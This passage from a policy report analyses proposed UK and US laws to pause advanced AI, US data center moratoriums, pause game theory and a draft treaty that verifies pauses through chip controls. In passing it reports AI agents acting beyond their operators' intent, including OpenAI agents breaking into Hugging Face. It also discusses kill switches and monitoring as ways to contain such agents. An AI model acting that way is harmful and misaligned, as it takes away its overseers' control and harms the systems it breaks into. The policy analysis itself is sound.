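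Finally, the company has a team of AI agents design the next model. The agents choose the experiments, run them overnight and begin training the best design before the engineers arrive. This breaches clause 14, the ban on accelerants, and counts as intentionally facilitating superintelligence under clause 7(1)(a). The managers could face life in prison and the company a fine of £200 million, plus up to about £274,000 for each day the breach continued. Lawyers could argue over whether the court had to destroy the coding model, because the destruction clause refers to items used to develop a superintelligence, and nobody has built one.

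The company could avoid clause 14 by having an engineer approve each design before the agents continued. The draft does not require the engineer to understand the design. Its clause on skills disregards human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory", but its clause on automated research has no such wording, so perfunctory approval might be enough.

METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests that leading developers already use AI heavily in their own research, though it is unclear how often a person approves each stage. Developers could probably adapt to the rule on automated research by adding human approvals, which would slow their research somewhat.

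It would be much harder to stop hacking skill from rising. The day before Sobel presented his bill, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, cited tests by the government's AI Security Institute in a written statement to Parliament, *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026). In those tests, the length of cyber tasks that frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, a more than fivefold increase per year, and the newest models were well ahead of that trend. Much of this probably comes from general progress in programming and in working through long tasks, so almost every new frontier model would trigger the presumption of risk. Unless developers learned to improve general abilities without improving hacking skill, the bill would in practice halt the training of better general-purpose models in Britain.

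The offenses apply when a substantial part of the work takes place in the United Kingdom. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so its researchers there could be liable for a training run on servers abroad. A company that did all the work in California could still sell the resulting model to British customers, unless the model was a superintelligence.

### Early action and its costs

The five-month doubling is also the best argument for acting on precursors. A law that applied only once a model could defeat the police would come too late, and Parliament can easily take a year to pass another. Under clause 29, the Home Secretary could order a developer to stop using a system whose skills were approaching a dangerous level, even if the developer had broken no rule. The order could last six months, and the Home Secretary could renew it after giving Parliament reasons.

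Narayan offered evidence for a narrower response. He wrote that existing security measures and thorough monitoring would almost certainly have prevented the summer's incidents, in which AI agents at OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute did things their operators had not intended. If so, better containment would have been enough this time. But these organizations are among the most expert in the world, and they did not take those measures. That is a good reason to make containment compulsory, but weaker evidence that Britain needs to ban the skills themselves.

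Security work would suffer most. Companies hire penetration testers to break into their networks and report the weaknesses. A startup that trained a model to do this job would be deliberately improving the model's ability to break into computers, and the draft has no exemption for security firms. The startup's founders could in theory go to prison for life, even if their product protected hospitals. Defenders could keep using existing models, but attackers abroad could use newer ones.

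The government would have the same problem. Narayan announced that the National Cyber Security Centre is leading work on Cyber Shield, a national cyber defense program that uses AI. If Cyber Shield needed a model trained to find weaknesses, the ban would apply, because the bill contains no exception for the intelligence services. Even the AI Security Institute might have to be careful, since testers sometimes train a model further to find the limits of its abilities. A license for vetted researchers would solve much of this problem. The draft requires the burden of its precaution rules to be proportionate to the risk, but that requirement does not apply to the main offense.

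The Home Secretary would have a great deal of discretion to write the precautions, choose which suppliers to monitor and issue suspension notices, which have no maximum length. The draft provides no special appeal, so a company would have to ask a court for judicial review. Most of the regulations would take effect without a vote unless either House objected, but Parliament would have to approve any skills added to the list. The Home Secretary would have to explain to Parliament how each precaution reduces a specific danger, and review the explanation at least every six months.

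That explanation would be hard to write well. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a House of Commons Library briefing, noted continuing disagreement about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. Sobel also chairs Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights. A week after he presented the bill, the committee recommended a much wider AI law with a single regulator and proportionate rules. *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (Joint Committee on Human Rights, 2026) quotes Sobel as saying that the rules should target the uses and kinds of development that pose the greatest risks. An independent regulator would ease some of the worry about ministerial power. Under Sobel's bill, the Home Secretary can delegate enforcement to a public body but remains responsible.

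### ControlAI's campaign in Parliament

ControlAI began approaching British politicians in late 2024 with about three policy advisers and no contacts in Parliament. California Insider reported that more than 100 lawmakers had joined its campaign by December 2025, including the former AI minister Viscount Camrose and the former defense secretary Lord Browne. In July, Fortune (2026) put the number at more than 125 and described Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP who now sits in the House of Lords, as leading the effort.

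The Lords held two debates on superintelligence in January. The speaker who opened the first, on January 8, warned that there were perhaps five years in which to protect humanity (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Lord Hunt, who secured the second, thanked ControlAI for its support. On its website, ControlAI invites parliamentarians to introduce its bill and helps members of the public write to their MPs.

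Support for the ban itself is smaller than these numbers suggest. The 125 had called for binding rules on the most powerful AI, and they include members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The letter that asked Burnham to back the bill had just over 70 signatures. Stan reported that its signatories were unusually varied, ranging from Labour's John McDonnell to the former Conservative minister Zac Goldsmith and Robin Butler, who once led the civil service. The campaign has very quickly made superintelligence a respectable subject in Parliament, but agreeing that it is a threat commits an MP to much less than voting for life sentences would.

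Other MPs have also raised the subject. Mansfield (2026), in *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate*, reported on October 26 that the Plaid Cymru MP Ben Lake would call that evening for an international agreement and limits on superintelligent AI. That was more than three weeks before what Davies described as the first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI.

### The government's refusal and the search for a treaty

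According to Figueiredo, the government said the bill was not the "right approach". Its own plans consist mostly of funding and guidance. Narayan's statement listed £115 million for two programs, one on AI and biological threats and the other to build a government team that can respond to incidents involving AI agents. He also said ministers would consider stronger protections for autonomous systems in the country's cybersecurity rules. A month later, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described the government as still struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover.

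Sobel and the government are closer on international action. Narayan wrote of AI's risks that "no country can address them alone". Clause 32 would require the Home Secretary to seek a worldwide ban with inspections, and with measures to bring in countries that refused to join. Britain would have to convene or co-host a ministerial meeting every six months and publish its negotiating aims in the first annual report. The Home Secretary would only have to try to secure the ban, since no British law can make other countries agree. Ministers could begin such talks now without a new law.

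In PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, Sobel accepted that his bill might not deliver an agreement by itself, but wrote that it would force the government to face the threat. He wants Britain to use its G20 presidency next year to start negotiations. He cited Geoffrey Irving, until recently the AI Security Institute's chief scientific officer, who thinks the best plan is not to build superintelligent AI yet. Irving's "yet" suggests a moratorium, whereas Sobel's bill sets no date or scientific finding that would end the ban.

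### The kill-switch amendment

In March 2026 Sobel and other MPs separately proposed an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It would let a minister order data centers to shut down as a last resort in an emergency. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* suggests that the amendment could put the first definition of superintelligence into UK law. That definition covers systems that can "autonomously compromise national security", so it would exclude human-controlled drones, which the ban might cover.

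The American AI Kill Switch Act would make developers maintain the means to stop their own models, while Sobel's amendment would apply to data centers. The amendment could help if a developer had lost control of its agents or refused to act, because the ban's emergency orders would not clearly cover a data center that only rents out servers. But using it could disrupt unrelated services, since the same building may hold a hospital's records or a bank's accounts. A minister could also use it only after somebody had noticed the problem, which took OpenAI nearly two weeks in July.

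The government rejected the idea in September. According to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), it argued that blocking dangerous models in Britain would do little if they remained available or developers built them elsewhere. That is a fair objection to using a shutdown to keep out a foreign model, but it is less convincing when the agents are running on British servers, because cutting the power would stop those copies even if others kept running abroad.

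The amendment has one practical advantage over the ban because it would amend a government bill and so does not need one of the few Fridays set aside for private members' bills. In PoliticsHome, Sobel urged the House of Lords to take it up this autumn. The Lords can add it against the government's wishes, but the Commons, where the government has a majority, can remove it.

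## The bill to halt data center construction

The Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act would halt data center construction in the United States. Sanders introduced it in the Senate as S. 4214 on March 25, 2026, and his office's announcement, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, called it "a reasonable pause to the development of AI". The bill would slow AI only indirectly, by limiting the supply of computing power, because it does not limit training runs or what a model may do.

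Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House companion, H.R. 9442, on June 24, according to her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). Its operative sections match the Senate text. Nine Democrats joined her that day, and five more did later. An Associated Press report carried by PBS, *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026), gave the proposal little chance in either chamber. Even so, Lansing, in *Can California Pass A Data Center Moratorium?* (2026), expects the next Congress to debate a national halt.

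### What counts as an AI data center

A site can fall under the U.S. Senate bill in two ways. First, the bill covers any facility, whatever its size, where a company develops or operates AI models "at scale". The bill does not define "at scale", so a five-megawatt building that runs a popular chatbot might qualify.

The second way depends on the equipment. A facility counts if it can draw more than 20 megawatts, roughly as much as 16,000 American homes, and either delivers at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack (a cabinet of servers) or cools its hardware with liquid. A rack full of ordinary servers typically draws about 10 kilowatts, while one full of current AI chips can draw more than 100. Connected sites under the same ownership count as one, so a company could not get under the 20-megawatt threshold by dividing a campus into smaller buildings.

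This second test does not mention AI, so it would cover a large supercomputer that forecasts the weather. The bill has no exception for universities, hospitals or government laboratories.

Twenty megawatts is small for 2026, but it is enough to train a serious model. A site of that size can hold about 14,000 of the chips that Meta used for Llama 3.1, including the power for cooling and networking. Each chip does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, so the site could repeat the whole training run in about 11 weeks:

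3.8 × 10²⁵ ÷ (14,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 6.8 million seconds

The halt would begin on the day the bill became law. No construction could start or "proceed", so builders would have to leave sites half-finished. The bill would also halt "upgrading" existing sites, but it does not define the term. Since it counts server racks as part of a data center, putting new racks of faster chips into an old building would probably be an upgrade, while replacing a broken chip with an identical one would probably be a repair. The wording could also stop an owner from installing quieter generators or a cooling system that uses less water, which would hurt the neighbors the bill is supposed to protect.

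The bill sets no penalties. The Secretary of Energy could issue subpoenas, demand written answers, inspect sites and make future permits depend on compliance. A company that kept building would presumably face a court order to stop, but no automatic fine. The superintelligence bill, by contrast, provides for 20-year prison terms.

### How the halt would end

The halt has no end date. It would last until Congress passed one or more laws that ensure all of the following:

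- The federal government reviews and approves AI products before release.
- Workers share in the gains from AI, through policies that prevent job displacement and through a public share of the companies' wealth.
- New or upgraded data centers do not raise consumers' electricity or other utility bills, worsen climate change or harm the environment.
- Affected communities can approve or reject each data center.
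- Data centers get no government subsidies, and create union jobs with strong labor standards.

One of these laws would also have to explicitly end the moratorium. Without that requirement, a builder could argue in court that Congress had already done enough to lift it, which could start a long legal fight.

Some of the conditions are nearly impossible to meet in full. Governments can retrain people who lose their jobs to a new technology, or support their incomes, but none has found a way to prevent all the losses. Almost any large building adds to carbon emissions. But one Congress cannot bind a later one, so a new law could lift the halt even if none of the conditions had been met. The list is best understood as the sponsors' opening demand in a negotiation.

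The bill would nonetheless change who gains from deadlock. Companies can keep building data centers while Congress argues about AI, but under the bill nobody could build them until Congress agreed. Because the Senate usually needs 60 votes to end debate, 41 senators could keep the halt in place for years. Ocasio-Cortez blames a range of harms, from sexual deepfakes to higher electric bills, on the lack of federal AI law. A halt would give some of the richest companies in the country a strong reason to want such a law quickly.

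A pause could become permanent without a majority voting for a permanent ban. An end date two or three years away, which most of the state proposals have, would remove most of that risk while keeping much of the pressure on the companies.

The bill's findings also overstate the industry's support. They quote Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic in favor of slowing down, but both supported this only if other countries did the same. The bill would halt construction in the United States whatever other countries did.

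### The ban on chip exports

The bill addresses foreign competition through an export ban. The Secretary of Commerce would have to block shipments of computing hardware for AI data centers, or for training or running AI at scale, to any country without laws comparable to those on the list above. The ban would also cover resale from one foreign country to another and transfers within a country.

The sponsors' summary, *Section by Section*, describes a ban on "advanced AI chips and computing hardware". The bill covers all semiconductors and anything containing an integrated circuit, including networking equipment and storage, if the buyer intends to use it for AI. No country, including the United States, has all the laws the bill requires. Britain, Japan and Germany would therefore lose access along with China, unless officials interpreted "comparable" very loosely.

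The bill's construction halt and export ban would together severely hurt a company such as Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train AI. Nvidia could not sell chips for new data centers in the United States and could sell few abroad. The export ban would make it harder for American companies to avoid the halt by building overseas, but it would also give other governments a reason to fund the development of their own chips.

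### Freezes in states and towns

While the federal bill has waited in committee, states and towns have started to halt construction themselves. Maine's legislature was the first to pass a statewide moratorium, which would have stopped permits for data centers of 20 megawatts or more until November 2027. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it on April 24. In her veto letter, she called a moratorium "appropriate" but objected that the bill had no exception for a $550 million project in Jay, a town that lost its paper mill in 2023 (Maine Governor's Office, 2026). The legislature upheld the veto, and Mills set up an advisory council instead (Maine Governor's Office, *Governor Mills Signs Executive Order to Establish Maine Data Center Advisory Council*).

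New York's legislature cut a proposed three-year halt to one year and passed it on June 4. Governor Kathy Hochul responded with an executive order on July 14, the first statewide moratorium to take effect. It pauses certain state environmental permits for data centers of 50 megawatts or more until officials finish studying the centers' effects. Hochul expects the study to take about a year, but Foley's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) points out that the order sets no deadline.

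The order is much narrower than the Sanders bill. It excludes sites used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care, according to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026). Projects whose permit applications were already complete can go ahead, and towns can still issue local permits. The legislature's version would also cover smaller sites and make large ones pay for programs in their host communities. It had not yet reached Hochul's desk on December 2, according to Dalban's *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* (2026). Hodgson Russ thought a veto likely in *Governor Hochul Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium in the U.S*.

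Nobody has a reliable figure for how much development the order has stopped. The headline of Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) is hard to reconcile with Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order* (2026), which mentions a single project in Genesee County worth $19.4 billion. The governor's staff expected the order to affect any project that still needed the permits.

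AI advocates feared that Hochul's order would embolden Democrats elsewhere (Long and Webb, 2026, *‘I wouldn't call it panic’*). The next big halt came three weeks later from a Republican, Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, who stopped approvals for data centers to join the state's power grid until officials had audited every applicant (Cobler, 2026, *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*). The grid operator faced requests for an estimated 474 gigawatts (Walton, 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*), more than five times the highest demand the Texas grid had met by 2023. Developers often apply for more power than they will use, so an audit makes sense even for a state that wants data centers. KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026) estimated that about 300 large projects could face delays,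 while many others fell outside the order.

Most other state bills have stalled. The Rockefeller Institute's *Updates on the Cloud* (2026) counted 14 states that had considered a moratorium by June 8, and only the legislatures of Maine and New York had passed one. The bills' size thresholds range from 1 megawatt in Virginia to 100 megawatts in Oklahoma and three other states. Instead of halting construction, Pennsylvania requires developers to pay for their own energy infrastructure and get the local government's consent before the state will issue permits, according to McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026).

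Towns and counties have gone much further. Lansing cites a tracker that counted 28 local measures by December 2025 and nearly 600 a year later, though it includes ordinary regulations as well as freezes. In August, McGuireWoods estimated that more than 100 local governments had outright bans or restrictions, and that $64 billion worth of projects had been blocked or delayed. Some freezes respond to a single proposal. In May, the town board of Lysander, New York, imposed a six-month freeze at a meeting where more than 350 residents turned out to oppose a 300-megawatt project. St. Lawrence County, also in New York, decided against its own freeze but urged its towns to consider them.

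Voters have been even more hostile. In April, voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, backed restrictions on future data centers by about two to one (Katzenberger, 2026, *Wisconsin city passes nation’s first anti-data-center referendum*). Monterey Park, California, voted 10,321 to 1,362 to ban data centers permanently, according to Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*, and the developer behind the dispute withdrew. On November 3, supporters of limits won 40 of 41 local contests. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot*, counted five full bans, 12 partial bans and only three temporary moratoriums.

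These contests took place mostly where people were already angry about a project, so the results overstate national opposition. But polls also show opposition. In October, 71 percent of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data centers, according to a Bowling Green State University survey cited in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). If Congress ever met the condition on local consent, many towns would probably keep refusing data centers after the national halt ended.

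### Electricity and water

Data centers in the United States used about 183 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, a little over 4 percent of the country's total. The Washington Examiner's *Here are the states and cities pushing back against data centers* cites Pew Research Center figures that put their use at about 426 terawatt-hours by 2030, an increase of 133 percent. McWard (2026), in *Data Centers*, a presentation for state legislators, puts their share of the country's electricity use at more than 9 percent by then. According to the findings of the Sanders bill, a single data center that Meta is building in Louisiana will use three times as much electricity as New Orleans.

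Demand from data centers can raise or lower household electricity bills. A utility that builds power plants and lines for a data center may spread the cost over all its customers, and when supply is tight, added demand raises the price for every buyer. But much of a grid's cost is fixed, so a large new customer can also lower everyone else's share of it.

The evidence on whether data centers raise electricity bills is mixed. In PJM, the grid that serves much of the country between New Jersey and Illinois, the independent market monitor blamed data centers for about $9.3 billion in extra payments to keep power plants available in 2025–26. Pew reported that average household bills would rise by about $16 a month in Ohio and $18 in western Maryland as a result. Yet researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found that between 2019 and 2024, prices had generally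 risen less in states where demand grew faster. The most likely explanation is that serving data centers costs little while a grid has spare capacity and much more once it runs out. Several grids are now at or near that point, so the evidence from 2019 to 2024 is a poor guide to the next few years.

A national halt would relieve that pressure, but it could also leave households with new costs. If a utility has already started building a power plant for a data center that the halt then blocks, somebody still has to pay for the plant, which regulators call a stranded asset. Hochul's order addresses the problem more directly by directing officials to consider making data centers pay for grid work in advance and contribute to an insurance pool. McGuireWoods reports that Florida, Tennessee, Oklahoma and New Jersey have passed laws to protect other customers from such costs, and that a federal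 Ratepayer Protection Act has left committee. Rules like these are much better suited to protecting household bills than a halt is.

The evidence on water is thinner. *11 US States Want to Ban Data Centers* (2026), from the trade site webhosting.today, reports that a large data center can use 5 million gallons a day, as much as a town of 50,000 people. It also cites an estimate from the University of California, Riverside, that water infrastructure for data centers could cost between $10 billion and $58 billion nationwide by 2030. The wide range shows how uncertain future demand is. The figure of 5 million gallons applies to sites with very high water use, and consumption depends heavily on design. Evaporating water is a cheap way to remove heat. Systems that recirculate the same liquid need far less water, but they often use more electricity.

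The bill's quarterly reports would list each site's water use, energy use, noise, emissions and jobs, so towns could check a developer's promises against the record of similar sites. Congress could require these reports without halting construction.

### Jobs, taxes and growth

Data centers employ many people during construction and few afterwards. Mills expected the Jay project to create more than 800 construction jobs and at least 100 permanent ones. That is about $5.5 million of investment for each permanent job, but 100 well-paid jobs matter a lot in a small town that has lost its mill. The developers also planned to reuse the mill's buildings, water supply and electrical equipment. The federal bill would have stopped the project, since it has no exception for reused sites or towns that want a data center.

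The developers of a 200-megawatt project in Ilion, New York, promise more than 274 permanent jobs, according to the Rockefeller Institute. That figure covers housing and shops as well as the data center.

Tax revenue is often the better local argument. The Monterey Park project would have brought in $5 million to $7 million a year, according to Stimson in *Monterey Park, CA Voters Back Permanent Data Center Ban*. For a city of about 61,000 people, that is about $80 to $115 per resident. Voters turned it down by a huge margin, so they evidently thought the noise, pollution and risk of higher bills outweighed the revenue. Many states also give part of the money back through tax breaks. Hochul wants to repeal New York's sales tax exemption for data centers, and Arizona, Illinois and Ohio have frozen some of their incentives.

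The economist Jason Furman estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) that building data centers had so far raised US gross domestic product by about 0.3 percent, or roughly $100 billion in an economy of more than $30 trillion. The effect is modest for such a large building boom because most of the money is spent on imported equipment, which adds to other countries' output. Furman put the gain at about 0.6 percent when he included the stock market boom that came with it.

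These numbers weaken the claim that a halt would wreck the economy, but a halt would still be costly. Construction workers would lose their jobs at once, before they could find work on other projects. Half of Furman's total comes from stock market gains, which investors could reverse in days if they lost faith in AI companies' growth. His estimate covers only what data centers have added so far, and the largest cost of a halt might be losing what people could later do with the computing power. Furman calls the present signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large", but a halt will cost much more if the productivity gains become clear and large.

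### Rationing computing power

The sponsors want to slow AI for the sake of safety, but the bill freezes the total amount of computing power without controlling its use. Suppose a company devotes 60 percent of its capacity to customers, 30 percent to experiments and 10 percent to its largest training run. After a halt, it could triple the capacity for that run by taking a third of the customers' share. Users would get slower answers, tighter limits and higher prices, but the next model would still arrive more or less on time. Companies that believe they are in a race would probably choose this.

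AI companies could not keep moving computing capacity from customers to research forever during a freeze. Each move would take more from the customers who pay for the research, and eventually there would be no capacity left to move. Better training methods would still let companies get more from the same chips. But companies have relied on rapidly growing computing power, so a freeze of several years would probably slow them considerably, while a freeze of one year would probably do little. A longer freeze would also limit how many copies of a model a company could set to work on AI research, because those copies would need chips from the same limited supply.

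The bill's effect would depend heavily on what "upgrading" means. New chips do more work for the same electricity, so owners allowed to replace old chips would keep adding capacity in the same buildings. If the bill forbids replacement, total computing capacity would stay flat and then fall as chips wear out. A court could read the text either way, and its reading might affect the pace of AI more than the ban on new buildings.

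The halt would do little about the models that exist today. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July using computers that were already running, which the bill would not have shut down. The pause in the superintelligence bill addresses the danger more directly because it depends on how much computation goes into a model. But to enforce it, officials would have to find out what happens inside data centers, which is harder than spotting a construction site.

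Scarcity would also help some of the companies that Sanders most wants to restrain. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta already own huge data centers, and a halt would stop anyone from building new ones to compete with them. They could charge more for the computing power they rent out, or keep it for their own models. Startups and universities that rent chips would pay the higher price, or might be unable to get any. Congress could reduce this advantage by reserving some existing capacity for smaller users or by taxing the extra profits, but the bill does neither during the halt. It demands that the companies share their wealth only as a condition for ending the halt.

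## Would a pause work? Rival countries, verification and the cost of delay

A law passed in one country cannot stop a laboratory in another, and critics of every kind of pause build on this fact. On the day Sanders introduced his data center bill, the Democratic senator Mark Warner called a moratorium "idiocy" and said it "simply means China is going to move quicker", according to Axios' *Sen. Warner calls AI data center moratorium championed by AOC "idiocy"* (2026). Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, had already warned in *Congress Shouldn't Stop AI Innovation* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026) that slowing down would let China write "the rules for the next century". The Washington Times (2026) quoted the interior secretary, Doug Burgum, as calling a data center moratorium "a complete capitulation" to China.

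These critics don't all oppose regulation. *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (Curi, 2026) reported that Warner wants the government to test the most advanced models, and Liccardo would give data centers faster permits on terms that protect local ratepayers. They object to stopping while a rival continues. ITIF states this objection most fully, arguing that an American ban would give China a strategic advantage "while doing nothing to eliminate the underlying risks". The case for stopping alone depends on both who would get ahead and whether the danger would shrink.

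### When stopping alone is a mistake

Suppose two countries each choose whether to race toward more capable AI or to pause. The numbers here are invented to show which facts matter. A country that races gains 10 points from the technology. If its rival pauses, the racer gains another 10 from being ahead and the rival loses 10. Racing also risks a catastrophe that would hurt both countries equally. The risk is zero if both pause, 20 percent if only one races, and 30 percent if both race, because each cuts corners to stay ahead.

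The table gives a country's expected score for each combination, at three different costs of catastrophe.

| Cost of a catastrophe to each country | Both pause | Race while the rival pauses | Pause while the rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 10 | −20 | −5 |
| 150 | 0 | −10 | −40 | −35 |
| 300 | 0 | −40 | −70 | −80 |

When a catastrophe counts as a loss of 50, each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore race and end up at −5, though both would have preferred 0. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Warner's argument fits it well.

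At 150, a country does best by copying its rival. Pausing alone is still a mistake, but neither country gains by breaking a pause the other is keeping. At 300, a country should pause even if its rival races, because having one fewer racer lowers the risk enough to make up for falling behind.

That last result depends on the risk falling from 30 to 20 percent when one country stops. If the remaining country is just as reckless without a rival, the risk stays at 30 percent and pausing alone is never worthwhile, however terrible the catastrophe would be. The argument that a country should stop at once because the danger is enormous therefore holds only if its stopping makes a catastrophe less likely.

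An agreement with inspections changes the result in two of the three cases. When a catastrophe means a loss of 50, a country that cheats gains 10 if nobody notices. If its rival catches it early and resumes racing, both end up at −5. Cheating is then worthwhile only if the chance of getting caught is below two-thirds, so inspectors can miss some violations and still deter cheating. When the loss is 150, cheating isn't worthwhile even if nobody notices. Inspections then serve mainly to reassure each country that the other will pause, and each should pause once it thinks the chance of that is more than one in three.

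Governments disagree about whether the main danger is an AI that nobody can control or one that obeys a rival country. Sanders has compared the AI race to the nuclear arms race and cited the disarmament talks between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev, according to The Hill (2026). In the same report, the physicist Max Tegmark warned that building AI systems before knowing how to control them would leave people "in a worse position than the neanderthals". An AI that nobody can control endangers its builder as well as everyone else, so there is little value in building it first. Racing makes more sense for Americans who mainly fear an AI that obeys the Chinese government.

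### Companies that would slow down together

The heads of the leading AI companies increasingly describe their position as a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that more than 1,200 employees of these companies signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", urging Washington to back an international framework that could slow AI development. Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the petition's wording. In June, Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause. It says it won't stop alone because a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" (quoted by Lawfare) and could leave everyone less safe if the least cautious developers caught up.

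Altman has proposed an international forum modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The forum would use access to AI models and markets as leverage to get countries to join, according to The Next Web's *AI's fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing*.

Not everyone believes the companies. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, wrote, "They could just stop." Other critics suspect established companies of wanting rules that would keep out competitors. A company can honestly want a joint pause and still race until it gets one, so continuing to race does not prove bad faith. But a company that doubts a treaty will ever exist risks little by supporting one. OpenAI paused its own training after the July break-in, according to Altman, so a leading company can stop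 briefly without waiting for its rivals.

### How long the American lead would last

What the United States would lose by pausing alone depends partly on how far behind China is. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached each open-weight model's score. On December 3, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

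Other measures give a longer lag. The research group Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with gaps from four to 14 months. It also found that the best open-weight models from any country have been four months behind on average since January 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that lag in cybersecurity for the top open-weight model, from the Chinese company Z.ai. All of these figures compare released models, and American companies may be keeping stronger ones private.

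The United States would lose a lead of three to seven months if it alone paused for long. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimated in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that the nearest Chinese company might catch up about six months after an American pause began.

But catching up is easier than overtaking. A company that is behind can train its model on a stronger model's answers (distillation) and copy methods that others have shown to work. If American models stopped improving, Chinese developers would need to find the next steps themselves, with less computing power. Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on compute last year as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). A six-month American pause would probably use up most of the American lead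 without putting China far ahead. Warner would very likely be right about a pause of several years.

China's shortage of chips also gives the United States something to bargain with. Washington could offer chips to countries that accept limits and refuse them to those that don't, which is the idea behind the export ban in the data center bill. The superintelligence bill would direct the government to seek international agreements, according to Sen. Bernie Sanders' office. But this leverage weakens as China learns to make better chips, so the United States would get more by negotiating while it still has the advantage.

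### How inspectors could check that a rival had stopped

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe, published a draft treaty in November 2025. The United States and China would sign first, then bring in other countries. The draft relies mainly on controlling chips.

Governments would begin by finding existing chips. Scher and colleagues suggest combining sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers, intelligence work and short-notice inspections. New chips are easier to track, because most come from one manufacturer, TSMC, which depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Anyone who owned a cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move it to a monitored site.

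Inspectors at each site would then check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange results constantly, so inspectors could limit the speed of the connections between them. A site that inspectors could not verify would have to close.

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) sets out limits on training, measured in total operations:

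- Below 10²², developers would need no permission.
- From 10²² to 10²⁴, they would have to submit their code, data and expected amount of computation. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run, and monitors could pause it.
- Above 10²⁴, training would be illegal.
- Additional training of an existing model would be illegal above 10²³.

These limits are very strict. Training Meta's Llama 3.1 took 38 times the computing power the treaty would allow, and the pause in the American superintelligence bill would start at ten times the treaty's maximum. People could keep using existing models, and the treaty's technical body could approve special training runs for narrow medical or safety purposes.

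The 16-chip rule fits the training limit fairly well. At about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second for each chip, someone with a legal private cluster would need five years to reach 10²⁴:

10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds

But a hundred such clusters working together could do it in 18 days. Each would use about as much electricity as 18 American homes, which is hard to notice from outside. Training is slower and harder across scattered sites than in one place, and the draft restricts research that would make it easier. A government could still try it in secret, though it would have to keep many engineers quiet for a long time.

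The larger weakness is political. An executive council, initially the United States and China, would have to approve short-notice inspections unanimously, so a member under suspicion might be able to block an inspection of its own sites. The draft partly makes up for this by having both countries gather their own intelligence. As a last resort, it allows targeted cyberattacks or military strikes on facilities developing superintelligence. Such a strike on China or the United States could start a nuclear war, so the threat would be credible mainly against weaker countries.

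Inspections also do little against a country that breaks the treaty openly. A country would have to give 12 months' notice to withdraw, but one that expelled the inspectors and had 100,000 H100s at one site could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about a month. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this problem and note that destroying the chips and the factories might extend the delay to a decade or more. They chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using existing AI.

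Scher and colleagues thought the 2025 draft treaty would work if governments adopted it at once, and stressed the need to stop before AI could automate much of its own research. After that point, inspectors would also have to control what existing models do. METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests that AI was already speeding up research considerably by November 2026, so a treaty signed now would need stricter rules on the use of models than the draft contains.

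### Better algorithms and fixed limits

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computation. Historically, the amount needed has fallen by two-thirds each year, according to research cited by Scher and colleagues. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today will take 10²⁴ in about two years. A fixed limit on training computation therefore permits more capable models every year, even if everyone obeys it.

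Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the network design behind most current language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven by itself. The historical average may understate future progress if AI systems now do much of the research.

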